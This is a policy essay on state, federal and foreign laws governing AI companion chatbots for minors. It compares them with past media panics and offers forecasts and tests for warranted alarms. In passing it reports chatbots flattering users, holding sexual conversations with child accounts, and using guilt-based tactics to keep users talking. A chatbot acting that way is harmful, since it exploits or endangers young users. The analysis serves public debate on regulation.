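Ambrose is right that the evidence for some of these rules is weak. But "scapegoating" is too strong a word for concern about flattery, since the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues found a small effect on satisfaction with real relationships. Letting parents choose the settings also does little to protect a child who hides an account from them.

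A more specific objection to New York's law is that it doesn't make clear what it forbids. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection, said it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (quoted in Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The Business Council, the state's main business lobby, said in its memo *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier version of the bill would effectively ban minors from useful tools, including educational ones.

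Connecticut's law has vague terms too. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* notes that it does not define "inappropriate emotional dependence".

The sponsors have mostly replied that waiting would be worse. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote both California laws, said the state had to prevent "another repeat of the social media disaster". Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, who co-wrote Adam's Law, stressed that legislators had negotiated with interested groups for months. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that New York Assemblymember Alex Bores cited Adam Raine's death and said legislators could no longer tell parents they were not taking children's safety seriously. These are reasons to act soon, but they do not answer the complaint that some rules are too vague to follow.

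### Congress and the courts

Bipartisan Senate bills show how widely the federal proposals differ. The GUARD Act, which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require age checks for everyone. The CHATBOT Act, from Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz, would instead make companies offer "family accounts" that let parents control their children's use. Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026) called it an early test of whether Congress can write rules that survive a First Amendment challenge.

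The SAFE KIDS Act, which John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced in June 2026, is closer to Adam's Law. It would require risk assessments, annual audits and alerts to parents when a child is in imminent danger, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). The Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee. None of the three had become law by late October, when Levy wrote that Congress was doing little to regulate AI.

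Congress could also override the states. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and this one directed officials to leave child safety out of the federal law they were to propose. A bill that senators were negotiating in September 2026 poses a larger risk to the states. It mainly concerns catastrophic dangers from the most advanced models, but *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published a text, so it was unclear whether companion laws would survive.

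No company or trade group appears to have challenged a companion law in court so far. This is only weak evidence that the laws are constitutional, because the strictest ones are not yet in force. The video game industry sued California before the state's sales ban took effect, and chatbot companies may do the same in the next few months. But they may hesitate, because a company that sues over a law named after a dead teenager can expect bad publicity.

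### What companies did on their own

Some companies restricted minors' use of their chatbots before the laws required it. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, after the Raines sued. The controls let parents set quiet hours and turn off ChatGPT's memory, and can alert them if a teenager seems to be in acute distress. Semafor's *Uncommon bonds* described such steps as a possible attempt to ward off federal regulation. Character.AI ended open-ended chats for minors that fall, and Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters in January 2026.

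Meta was also under pressure after Reuters reported that an internal company document had permitted romantic conversations with children. Meta said the notes allowing this were erroneous and removed them. Each company chose its own limits and can change them, as the dispute over Character.AI's bankruptcy has shown.

### Italy, Australia and China

Italy acted against an AI companion app before any American state passed a law on them. In February 2023 its data protection authority ordered the maker of Replika to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and the lack of age checks. The authority fined the company €5 million in 2025. It relied on privacy law, so it did not have to prove that Replika had damaged anyone's mental health.

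In Australia, trade groups draft industry codes, and once the online safety regulator registers a code, companies must follow it or face fines of up to A$49.5 million. Since March 2026, the codes have required AI companion services to keep sexual material and content that encourages self-harm away from children, and to check users' ages where the risk is high.

China's internet regulator proposed rules on human-like AI in December 2025 that would regulate conversations more closely than the four American laws described above. Companies would have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use and get a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a minor. If a user spoke explicitly of suicide, a human employee would have to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact. None of the American laws requires a human to step in.

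## How coverage became rules, and which rules lasted

In *The Chatbot Moment*, the Future of Privacy Forum counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states early in 2026. By September, 12 states had a law on AI companions, so at least 22 of those 34 had none. Earlier media panics also produced far more headlines than binding rules. The table counts years up to December 2026.

| Case | Dominant frame | Remedy demanded | Main rule obtained | Years in force | How it ended |
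|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comic books | Publishers corrupted innocent children | No sales of crime comics to children | Comics Code, 1954 | 57 | The last major publishers left in 2011 |
| Dungeons and Dragons | A game took over players' minds | Warnings on the books and in advertisements | No general rule, only local bans | None | The campaign group closed in 1997 |
| Video games, 1993 | Companies sold gore to children | A federal warning system | ESRB ratings, 1994 | 32 | Still in use |
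| Video games after Columbine | Games trained or numbed young killers | Fines for selling to minors | California's sales ban, 2005 | None | Courts blocked it before it took effect |
| Suicide reporting | Sensational stories led to imitation | Restraint by editors | Voluntary guidelines, from 1987 in Austria | 39 | Still in use |
| Social media | Companies hooked children for profit | Age limits and redesign | Meta's settlement with 48 states, 2026 | Under 1 | Most terms expire after 10 years |
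| AI companions | A company released a defective product | Safeguards for minors, and damages | At least 14 state laws | About 1 for the oldest | Three are in force and the rest start in 2027 |

The best-supported concerns did not lead to the strictest rules. Researchers have good evidence that suicides rise after heavy coverage of a celebrity's death, yet the guidelines on such coverage are mostly voluntary. Comics came under a stricter code, which even banned werewolves, although the case against them relied on a psychiatrist's altered case notes.

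### Does news coverage move legislators?

Political scientists disagree about how much news coverage affects what politicians do. *The contingency of the mass media's political agenda setting power* (Walgrave and Van Aelst, 2006) describes several studies that found little or no effect. Jack Walker examined three safety laws that passed the US Senate and found that the *New York Times* had followed the legislative process instead of leading it. John Kingdon interviewed Washington insiders and concluded that examples of media influence were "fairly rare", because reporters mostly cover what the government is already doing.

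*Again, the almighty mass media* (Walgrave, 2008) suggests that findings on the media's political influence conflict partly because some researchers measure what politicians say and others measure laws and budgets. *Minimal or Massive* (Van Aelst and Walgrave, 2011) reports that most studies finding fairly strong effects looked at parliamentary debates or politicians' public statements, and fewer looked at policies with real consequences. *Politicians' selection*, a study of how politicians choose which news reports to act on, also finds that coverage does not affect them automatically.

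In the older panics, too, coverage reliably led to speeches, hearings and bills. After the 2012 school shooting in Newtown, Connecticut, Senator Jay Rockefeller introduced a bill to have the National Academy of Sciences study violent video games. The bill died at the end of the session, according to the Comic Book Legal Defense Fund (CBLDF). Introducing a bill takes a legislator little more effort than giving a speech, so the 98 chatbot bills are weaker evidence of the coverage's influence than the laws that passed.

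Dungeons and Dragons is the most awkward case for the theory, because years of hostile coverage did not produce even a warning label.

Political action also caused some of the coverage. The *New York Times* ran its front-page story about William Gaines because senators had called a hearing, and the cover with the severed head became famous because Senator Kefauver held it up. Comparing the number of stories with the number of laws therefore overstates the media's influence.

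Framing seems to affect the kind of rule more than whether there is one. Critics of comics complained about pictures and plots, and the Code regulated both. In the chatbot debate, EPIC, which wrote its model bill with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's group Fairplay, calls it a "simple truth" that chatbots are products and not people. Several of the new laws accordingly include default settings and safety procedures, as well as limits on what a chatbot may say.

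Stories about grieving parents may also have affected whom the laws protect. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) describes a lawsuit over the death of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old who died by suicide after forming a relationship with Google's Gemini. The time limits in Adam's Law would not have applied to him. But courts have long given states more freedom to protect children than adults, so cautious legislators might have written the laws this way even without those stories.

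The timing of California's laws suggests that coverage strengthened an interest legislators already had. Senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243 in January 2025, three months after Megan Garcia sued over her son's death and seven months before Adam Raine's parents sued over his. Tech Policy Press' *States step in where Congress stalls on AI safeguards for kids* reports that protecting minors had been one of Padilla's priorities and that the issue hit especially close to home after Adam's death. Padilla's next bill was much stricter than SB 243.

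### What the regulated industries had in common

Comics publishers adopted codes in 1948 and 1954, both in response to heavy bad publicity. The first had failed by about 1950, while the second lasted for decades. By 1954 a Senate subcommittee was threatening further action, and wholesalers soon refused comics without the new code's seal. Those two pressures explain the difference better than the amount of coverage does.

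Agreement is also easier when a few companies dominate an industry. In 1985, the few large companies that sold most American records accepted a kind of warning that Dungeons and Dragons never had to carry.

Coverage is also more likely to lead to rules when critics can point to the harm in the product. A senator could hold up a comic or play a clip from Night Trap, but most of what worried parents about Dungeons and Dragons took place in the players' imaginations.

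The threat of a law was probably the most important of these causes, because publishers of comics and games adopted strict rules only when they faced one. But someone also has to enforce the rules, as console makers and large shops did for game ratings. Newspaper editors in the United States face neither a threatened law nor an enforcer, which helps explain why their guidelines are weak despite the good evidence.

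These cases are too few to separate the causes properly, and they are all famous. The table could not include alarms that never reached the newspapers, even if they led to rules.

AI companions meet most of the conditions for regulation. Legislators have already acted, a few companies make the most popular chatbots, Apple and Google control the main app stores, and critics can quote exact words from chat logs. But app stores can't control open models that people download and run on their own computers.

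### Which kinds of rule last

The next table ranks six kinds of rule by how likely a new American rule of each kind is to stay in force for ten years. The ranking is a judgment based on a few cases, and adjacent ranks could easily be in the wrong order.

| Rank | Kind of rule | How it has fared | What it did about the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Age ratings | Game ratings have lasted 32 years, and film ratings 58 | Shops sold far fewer M-rated games to minors, but nobody has shown an effect on behavior |
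| 2 | Industry codes | The Comics Code lasted 57 years, but the 1948 version failed quickly | No visible effect on delinquency |
| 3 | Court settlements | They usually last for their agreed term | Fortnite players got refunds, and it is too early to judge Meta's |
| 4 | Design rules | American courts have split, and South Korea's night-time block lasted ten years | The Korean rule added about a minute and a half of sleep |
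| 5 | Required warnings | A judge blocked Colorado's, and three more states face lawsuits | Unknown |
| 6 | Content rules | Courts struck down most of the sales bans on comics and games that companies or booksellers challenged | Few bans operated long enough to test |

Age ratings last longest because they sort products instead of forbidding them, so publishers have little reason to sue. Industry codes that forbid whole genres need a determined enforcer. Settlements are hard to overturn because the company has agreed to them, but they expire and depend on the company's survival, as Character.AI's bankruptcy showed.

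The record on design rules is changing quickly. In August 2026 a federal judge again refused to block California's limits on algorithmic feeds for children. Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* reports that the judge does not consider algorithms that predict what a user will find interesting to be protected speech. California has since passed a broader law that requires social media companies either to remove features such as infinite scroll for users under 16 or to exclude those users (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

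Meta, TikTok and Google sued over the new law in November. They rely on both the First Amendment and Section 230, according to Law360's *Meta, TikTok, Google Say Calif. Teen Feed Ban Is Censorship*. The industry group NetChoice has also sued over New York's SAFE for Kids Act (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*). These cases could move design rules up or down the ranking within a year or two.

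Warnings have a worse record when scientists disagree about the danger. Cigarette warnings have lasted since the 1960s because the facts are settled. NetChoice is now challenging mental health warnings on social media in Minnesota, California and New York, arguing that the states are forcing companies to repeat a government message. Foster (2026), in *NetChoice Sues New York*, objects to New York's warnings as "state-scripted".

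Legislators kept passing content rules long after it was clear that judges would reject them. Kenyota (2008) counted at least seven states that had passed, in about four years, laws on selling violent video games to minors. Judges blocked one law after another, and Illinois had to pay more than $500,000 toward the industry's legal costs.

The ranking looks different outside the United States. Canada kept its ban on crime comics for 69 years, and Britain still has one after 71. Neither country had a First Amendment that publishers could use to challenge the ban, and few people cared enough about an unused law to repeal it.

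### Who gains from a rule that does no good

*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) uses public choice theory, which assumes that legislators, officials and companies look after their own interests, to argue against laws written for particular technologies. It takes one main idea from the economist George Stigler, who wrote in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. It takes another from Mancur Olson, who explained that the public rarely stops them because millions of people who would each lose a little mostly won't organize, while a few companies with a lot at stake will.

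Once in place, the Comics Code fit these ideas fairly well. It cost the publishers of crime and horror comics a great deal, and several gave up. Each reader lost little, and many were too young to vote. Publishers of milder comics lost some competitors. John Goldwater, the longtime president of the association that ran the Code, was a founder of Archie Comics, which had little to fear from a ban on horror. Wholesalers could easily answer angry parents by pointing to the Code. Nobody with power over the Code had much reason to ask whether it reduced delinquency, and it had no expiry date that would have forced them to.

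Self-interest better explains why the Code lasted than why publishers adopted it. Dickinson points out that they agreed to it only under threat of regulation. Dell, the leading publisher of children's titles, could have used the Code against its rivals but did not join.

In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle described a common kind of political alliance as "bootleggers and Baptists". Both groups favored laws that closed bars on Sundays, the Baptists on principle and the bootleggers because they could then sell liquor without competition. The video game hearings had a partial version of this alliance. Nintendo had removed the blood from its version of Mortal Kombat and lost sales to Sega, so it had a commercial reason to welcome criticism of violent games. The campaign against Dungeons and Dragons had moral fervor, but no company stood to make money from a warning label.

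Legislators can benefit from a law even if it never takes effect. Those who voted to ban sales of violent games could tell parents they had acted, while taxpayers paid the legal costs.

Dickinson's main modern example is California's 2018 privacy law. A wealthy real estate developer had threatened to put a stricter measure on the ballot. Legislators hurried to pass their own version first, and industry lobbyists helped soften it. Large companies could also afford compliance more easily than small ones.

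Adam's Law has a similar history, except that OpenAI had backed the ballot measure that came before it. Lecher quotes OpenAI as saying the law "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools". The company already has parental controls, while a smaller rival will have to build them. Dickinson mentions that the social network Bluesky left Mississippi after the state required age checks, and that Mastodon said it could not afford to comply.

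But the theory can be made to fit almost any outcome, and some evidence counts against it. Adam's Law exempts smaller companies from audits until 2032, which a large company trying to crowd out competitors would not want. During negotiations, legislators also added a ban on AI romance with minors. OpenAI probably got a law it can accept, but not the one it would have written.

The theory fits some of the weaker state laws better. NPR found that some laws enacted in 2026 will exempt most of the popular chatbots. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance told Transformer that such bills would be "cementing the status quo" because legislators would feel they had fixed the problem. A company may therefore prefer a weak law to no law.

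Dickinson would rather let judges apply old principles, such as negligence and fraud, to new products. General consumer law worked against the maker of Fortnite, which gives this view some support. However, Dickinson's history of needless laws includes elevator laws, and elevators did kill people when ropes broke. Some early elevator laws were silly, and one appears to have protected the jobs of male operators, but others required safety clutches and automatic doors. Waiting for lawsuits also means that a court can't act until somebody has been hurt.

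### The companion laws, provision by provision

*Common Chatbot Provisions* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) sorts the state and federal proposals by subject. Sorting the new laws by legal type instead gives a rough idea of how each provision would fare if a company challenged it. A judge can usually block one provision and leave the rest of a law in force.

| Provision | Kind of rule | Closest precedent | Chance of surviving |
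|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | Warning that states a plain fact | Lists of ingredients | High |
| Procedure for referring users to a crisis line | Safety procedure | None, but few companies object | High |
| No posing as a therapist or doctor | Content rule against deception | Fraud and licensing laws | High |
| No sexually explicit material for minors | Content rule | *Paxton* | High |
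| No encouragement of self-harm | Content rule | State laws against urging suicide | Fairly high |
| Memory and notifications off for minors | Design rule | California's limits on feeds | Fairly high |
| Age checks | Age assurance | *Paxton* and the Ohio ruling | About even |
| Risk assessments | Required report | A California rule blocked in 2024 | About even |
| No guilt or pleading when a minor leaves | Part content, part design | Laws on deceptive sales tactics | About even |
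| Limits of one and two hours | Design rule | Virginia's blocked time limit | Below even |
| No flattery, personal opinions or claims of emotion | Content rule | *Brown* | Low |

The notice that a chatbot is not human states an undisputed fact, while the mental health warnings that NetChoice is fighting make companies take sides in a scientific argument. An hourly reminder is slightly more vulnerable to a legal challenge than a single notice because a company could call the repetition an unnecessary burden.

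In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California requirement that websites assess and report the risk of children seeing harmful material. The judges reasoned that the state was making companies give opinions about speech. Adam's Law will be safer from a similar ruling if regulators ask about functions, such as memory, rather than ideas.

The rule on users leaving a chat is the hardest to classify. Connecticut's version covers what the chatbot says, but its purpose is to stop a company from using false distress to hold a child's attention. Washington's governor proposed a similar ban on "manipulative engagement techniques", according to Axios' *Washington state considers sweeping new AI regulations* (2026). A state could defend such rules by comparing them to laws against high-pressure selling and citing De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, in which the tactics kept people talking.

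New York's ban on personal opinions has no comparable support. It stops a chatbot from telling a 16-year-old which of two novels is better. Even a judge who worried about AI companions might find that the ban restricts far more speech than necessary.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Age ratings have the best record in the table, but they may be the hardest rule to transfer to chatbots. A companion generates its replies during the conversation, so nobody can check them in advance the way Charles Murphy's staff checked each comic. The ESRB can watch a video of a game's most extreme scenes, but a chatbot has no fixed set of scenes. A rating would have to be based on samples of its behavior, and the company could change the model the next day.

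A companion also adapts to its user. Two teenagers with the same app may be using different products after a month, and OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. An inspection before release could miss both problems. But a company can correct a fault for all its users at once, whereas a comics publisher could not fix copies it had already sold.

Chatbot companies keep records of conversations, which should make it easier to learn whether a rule works. The senators who investigated comics could only ask for long-term research. When California's time limits begin, the companies will be able to see whether teenagers stop, switch accounts or argue with the chatbot about the limit. It is uncertain whether anyone else will see this, because the final version of Adam's Law dropped the plan to give researchers access to audit data. A useless rule could therefore last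 a long time even though companies have the evidence against it.

The courts have also changed. Most of the failed content rules date from *Brown* in 2011 or earlier. Since *Paxton* in 2025, judges have had more room to uphold age checks, and the Sixth Circuit's decision on Ohio's social media law suggests they will do so. Techdirt writers Masnick and Gellis had warned that *Paxton* was unlikely to stay limited to pornography. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court also made it harder to strike down an entire law before it takes effect, because the challenger must address all the ways the law might apply.

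No higher court has decided whether a chatbot's output is speech, a question the judge in *Garcia* left open. If courts decided it was not, the content rules in the companion laws would move from the bottom of the ranking to near the top, and *Brown* would be of little help to companies.

### Six forecasts

These forecasts are inferences from the cases above as of December 5, 2026. The probabilities are rough judgments, with no statistical model behind them.

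| Forecast | Probability | Date | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company or trade group will sue to block a state companion law | 80% | July 1, 2027 | Nobody has filed such a suit |
| A judge will block at least one of New York's 12 feature bans | 50% | December 31, 2027 | No court has blocked any of the 12 |
| Congress will not have overridden state companion rules for minors | 85% | December 31, 2027 | A federal law that overrides them |
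| California's two-hour default limit will be in force | 60% | July 1, 2028 | A court, Congress or the legislature has suspended or removed it |
| California will still require chatbots to disclose that they are not human | 85% | December 31, 2028 | The requirement is no longer enforceable |
| No outside body will run an age-rating system that at least three of OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic have joined | 75% | December 31, 2028 | Three of the four have joined one |

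A lawsuit is likely because the industry has sued over almost every other recent state law on children and social media. New York is the most likely target because its law takes effect on January 1 and includes the provisions that are hardest to defend in court. A ruling that blocks one of the law's bans is less likely than a lawsuit, because a judge would also have to issue it within a year.

The two-hour limit is more likely to last than its legal weakness suggests. OpenAI supports Adam's Law, and Meta has already accepted a similar limit on Instagram. A company would also have to explain to the public why it was challenging a law named after Adam Raine.

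Several proposals in Congress could change all this. In June the White House offered to support federal online safety laws in exchange for blocking state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*). A House draft from the same month would stop states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). That wording might not cover rules about how a finished chatbot treats children. The Senate draft that Stan described in September would also impose a duty of care on AI companies, which might replace some state protections with a federal one.

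ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI, six months after the president had warned them not to. Members of Congress who voted to cancel states' child safety rules would also have to explain the vote to parents, so any federal law that passes is likely to leave at least some of those rules in place.

The forecast about ratings goes against the historical pattern, since comics and game publishers each created an industry-wide system when they faced a threat. Chatbot companies face a similar threat, but each already has its own controls, and many states have passed laws without waiting for a shared code. A federal bill that could credibly pass would make a common system more likely, since game companies promised ratings in 1993 once senators threatened to legislate.

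## How to tell a panic from a warranted alarm

Parents who heard the alarms over comics, Dungeons and Dragons and chatbots could not wait decades to learn who was right. Some kinds of evidence can show much sooner whether an alarm is more likely to be warranted or a moral panic, though they rarely settle the matter.

### Seven tests

Doctors face the same problem when they suspect a cause of a disease. In *The Environment and Disease*, the statistician Austin Bradford Hill (1965) listed nine things to consider before deciding, and insisted that none was essential. *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* points out that many researchers then used the list as a checklist, which Hill never intended. The first three tests below and the sixth adapt items from Hill's list, and the others suit an alarm about a commercial product.

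- A stated mechanism: critics explain how the product does harm, in enough detail that the explanation could prove wrong. If people learn a suicide method from news reports, for example, deaths by that method should rise more than others.
- Harm above the base rate: users come to harm more often than similar people who don't use the product. Hill describes a nickel refinery in Wales where 16 of about 1,000 workers and pensioners died of lung cancer in ten years, when national death rates predicted one.
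- An effect that grows with exposure: in Hill's figures for doctors, lung cancer killed 0.07 in every 1,000 nonsmokers a year, 0.57 of those who smoked up to 14 cigarettes a day and 2.27 of those who smoked 25 or more.
- Evidence from people with no stake: the researchers would lose nothing by finding the opposite. Campaigners, companies and lawyers in a lawsuit all would.
- Company records: internal studies or complaints show that the company itself found a problem. It had no reason to invent one.
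- Harm that changes when the product changes: after the nickel refinery made certain changes in 1923, no man who started work there developed cancer of the nose, which had killed 11 of the older workers and pensioners in ten years. Nobody had yet identified the substance responsible.
- A remedy aimed at the alleged cause: if critics blame one feature and want to ban another, they may not believe their own explanation.

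The strongest tests are whether harm exceeds the base rate and whether it changes with the product. A proposed mechanism is a weaker test, because nearly every alarm comes with one and a true explanation can sound silly at first. Hill mentions a 19th-century essayist who thought it ridiculous for a ship's passenger with typhus to blame the vermin on board, though lice do spread typhus. The proposed remedy is the weakest test, because a danger can be real even if the law meant to address it is badly designed.

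### Scoring the six cases

The table applies the tests to the main claim in each case. It scores the four older cases on what people could have known in the year shown. "No" means the critics' evidence failed the test, and "unknown" means nobody had looked properly.

| Test | Comics, 1955 | Dungeons and Dragons, 1990 | Video games, 2011 | Suicide reporting, 1998 | Social media, 2026 | AI companions, 2026 |
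|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated mechanism | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harm above the base rate | No | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Unknown |
| Grows with exposure | Unknown | Unknown | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Evidence from people with no stake | No | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Company records | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Does not apply | Yes | Partly |
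| Changes when the product changes | Unknown | Unknown | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Remedy aimed at the cause | No | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |

The alarms over comics and Dungeons and Dragons do badly, but many of their marks are "unknown". In 1955 nobody could have proved that comics were harmless, but people could have seen, as Frederic Thrasher did in 1949, that Fredric Wertham's evidence gave no reason to think they were harmful.

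Suicide reporting is rated only "partly" on the test for changes in the product because the Vienna figures were small and came after a peak. The company records test does not apply because newspapers don't track what happens to their readers.

Video games get a "no" because youth violence fell while game sales rose sharply. A critic who claimed only that games make children slightly more likely to push and shout could fairly object to that "no", because crime figures would not show such an effect.

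Social media was the hardest to score. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that surveys and other observational studies often find worrying links, while randomized trials tend to find small, conflicting or no effects.

Even the small numbers are hard to interpret. In a doctoral thesis, Orben found that wearing glasses was linked to low well-being among teenagers 1.45 times as strongly as digital technology was. In the same data, the link for smoking marijuana was only 1.14 times as strong as the link for technology, yet few parents would consider marijuana as harmless as glasses. Orben also warns that an average close to zero can hide a group of teenagers who are badly affected. "Partly" is the right mark for most of the social media column. Company records are the exception, because Meta's own experiment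 found that people felt better after a week without Facebook.

AI companions pass the mechanism test because many of the fears about them are specific. *What Parents Can See* (2026) sorts the worries posted on parents' and teenagers' Reddit forums. Some people fear that a chatbot always agrees with its user, and others that it replaces real friends. Researchers have begun to test both ideas.

The biggest gap in the table is the base rate. It is listed as "unknown" because nobody has compared rates of death or serious illness between young people who use AI companions and similar young people who don't.

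The exposure entry reads "partly" because warmer chatbots made people more attached, but no trial has assigned anyone to use one for hours a day. Parents and experts also disagree about how much exposure matters. *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025) showed both groups excerpts from real conversations between young people and companions. Parents often considered a conversation risky as soon as self-harm or emotional dependence came up, while experts looked at how often such conversations happened and how long they went on. The experts' approach is better for dependence, which builds up over time, but the parents have a point about self-harm, since one bad reply at the wrong moment could be enough to cause harm.

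OpenAI's records show that its safeguards failed more often in longer conversations, but a safeguard can fail without anyone being injured, so that entry is also "partly". The remedies vary too much for a single mark. Referral to a crisis line directly addresses an alleged cause, while New York's ban on personal opinions does not.

AI companions therefore look more like social media than like comics. But their column combines claims with very different levels of evidence. For example, testers have recorded chatbots having sexual conversations with accounts registered to children, while nobody has shown that chatbots have raised the number of suicides. Scoring the claims separately, as in the graded table of harms above, makes more sense than asking whether the whole alarm is a panic.

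The outcomes of the cases in the table were already known when they were scored, which makes it easy to choose tests that give the right answers. Six cases are also too few to check whether the tests work. A better trial would be to score new alarms now and compare the scores with the outcomes in ten years.

### Why headlines and hearings are weak evidence

None of the seven tests concerns the amount of news coverage or whether Congress has held a hearing. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, explains why. It shows how much a new piece of evidence should change the odds that an alarm is warranted:

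new odds = old odds × (share of warranted alarms with this evidence ÷ share of panics with it)

If lurid headlines accompany both kinds of alarm equally often, the fraction in brackets is 1 and the odds stay where they were.

The sociologist Allan Mazur studied 31 public controversies about technology and health in the United States between 1948 and 1971. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book, 18 of the warnings proved valid and 13 did not. Warnings that reporters or their sources had hyped were just as likely to be valid as the rest.

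Mazur's totals can serve as the starting point for an example. The odds are 18 to 13, so a warning picked at random has a 58% chance of being valid. Suppose that 60% of valid warnings and 60% of false ones got lurid coverage:

(18 × 0.6) to (13 × 0.6) = 10.8 to 7.8, which is still 58%

Now suppose independent researchers find that the harm grows with exposure, and that such a finding turns up in 50% of valid warnings but only 10% of false ones:

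(18 × 0.5) to (13 × 0.1) = 9 to 1.3, which is 87%

Both pairs of percentages are made up. Only the 18 and the 13 are real.

The same calculation applies when researchers have found no such effect. Half of the valid warnings would still lack the finding, as would 90% of the false ones. The odds that a warning is valid become 9 to 11.7, a probability of 43%. The missing evidence lowers the probability, but not by much. It should matter even less in the first years of an alarm, because hardly anyone has had time to look for the effect.

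The result also depends on the starting odds. Mazur's cases mostly involved chemicals, drugs and other physical hazards, and alarms about media may prove right less often. If only one in five media alarms proved right, the exposure finding would raise the probability that an alarm is warranted from 20% to 56%. A second study that used the same flawed survey would not justify multiplying the odds again, because it would share the first study's errors.

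Hearings, like headlines, probably don't help distinguish a panic from a warranted alarm. Senators held them on comics, video games and chatbots, and Orben's account of why politicians attack new technologies applies whether or not the danger is real. But all 31 warnings Mazur studied became national controversies, so his result can't show whether alarms that reach the front page are more likely to be valid than those that don't. A lurid story may also contain good evidence, such as part of a chat log, which readers should give weight to regardless of the size of the headline.

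Mazur did find two useful signs. Warnings were more often valid when they came from ordinary research at a recognized scientific institution rather than from officials or campaigners, and when they appeared alone rather than amid other health scares. The second sign counts slightly against the alarm over AI companions, which followed closely on the one over social media. But neither sign is reliable in a single case. Rachel Carson, who warned about the pesticide DDT in *Silent Spring*, wrote as a journalist for a public already worried about other chemicals, according to *Resources*.

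### Acting before the answer is known

Legislators often have to decide while the probability is somewhere in the middle. The economist Talbot Page proposed balancing the social costs of the two possible errors, treating a safe thing as dangerous and a dangerous thing as safe, as a National Academies report explains. A simple version of that idea is to adopt a measure when:

probability that the harm is real × size of the harm × share the measure prevents > cost of the measure

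Here are two measures for American minors, a cheap one and an expensive one. Every number is invented to illustrate the method.

| | Referral to a crisis line | Ban on AI companions for minors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the harm is real | 30% | 30% |
| Size of the harm, if real | $500 million a year | $500 million a year |
| Share prevented | 10% | 40% |
| Expected benefit | $15 million a year | $60 million a year |
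| Cost | $5 million a year | $240 million a year |
| Worth adopting? | Yes | No |

The referral rule is worth adopting even though the harm is probably not real at that scale, because the rule's expected benefits would outweigh its burdens at any probability above 10%. A legislator who thinks the alarm is mostly a panic could therefore still vote for it. Ambrose also supports rules of this kind.

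The ban prevents four times as much harm but costs far more. If seven million teenagers use chatbots for social or personal purposes, 40% of them stop, and each one who stops loses something worth $50 a year, the loss comes to $140 million a year. Age checks for everyone add $100 million, for a total of $240 million. Even if the harm were certain, the ban would fail the test, because it would prevent only $200 million of harm a year. If the probability of harm is 30%, the harm would have to be at least $2 billion a year to justify the ban.

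The result depends most on the assumption about lost benefits. If teenagers lost nothing of value, the ban's only cost would be the $100 million for age checks, and it would be worth adopting at any probability above 50%. People who agree about the danger may therefore disagree about a ban because they disagree about whether companions do teenagers any good.

The share of harm that a ban would prevent is also uncertain. Australia's experience with social media suggests it would be well below 100%. Molly Buckley, who opposes such bans, reports in a post in Techdirt's *Moral panic* that a majority of young Australians can still get access. The teenagers who evade a companion ban may be the most attached users, in which case a 40% drop in users could reduce harm by much less than 40%.

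A measure can also do harm, which should count against it. In 1976 the United States acted against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and the response led to some deaths. A ban on AI companions might cut off a teenager who confides in nobody else. Some proposals are meant to avoid this kind of harm by restricting only products that prove dangerous. Bernstein (2026), in *From bans to recalls*, treats companion chatbots as a public health matter and favors recalls, which would leave safer products on the market.

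The rule treats a small chance of a disaster the same as a certain minor nuisance if their expected harm is equal. It also leaves out free speech, so a measure that satisfies the rule could still fail strict scrutiny. And it doesn't count any benefit from waiting, which may be wise if good evidence will arrive soon and the measure would be hard to repeal.

### The panics people remember

One objection to drawing lessons from past panics is that people remember them because they were wrong. In *A Brief History of Moral Panics Concerning Kids and Their Chosen Media*, the psychologist Peter Gray goes from Victorian penny dreadfuls through films and comics to video games, and predicts that the fear of smartphones and social media "will fade before long". The history is accurate in outline, but it cannot support the prediction. A list of moral panics like Gray's leaves out every alarm that proved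 right, such as the one over suicide reporting, so it will always suggest that the next alarm is wrong.

Lists of false alarms can also contain mistakes. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 alleged cases of governments regulating a danger that was not real. They concluded that only four were false alarms: the 1976 swine flu, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a corn disease. In about a third of the cases, the danger was real. Acid rain, for instance, had damaged some mountain forests, according to a US government program. In another third, scientists had not settled the question. Most of the rest either never led to regulation or involved some other risk.

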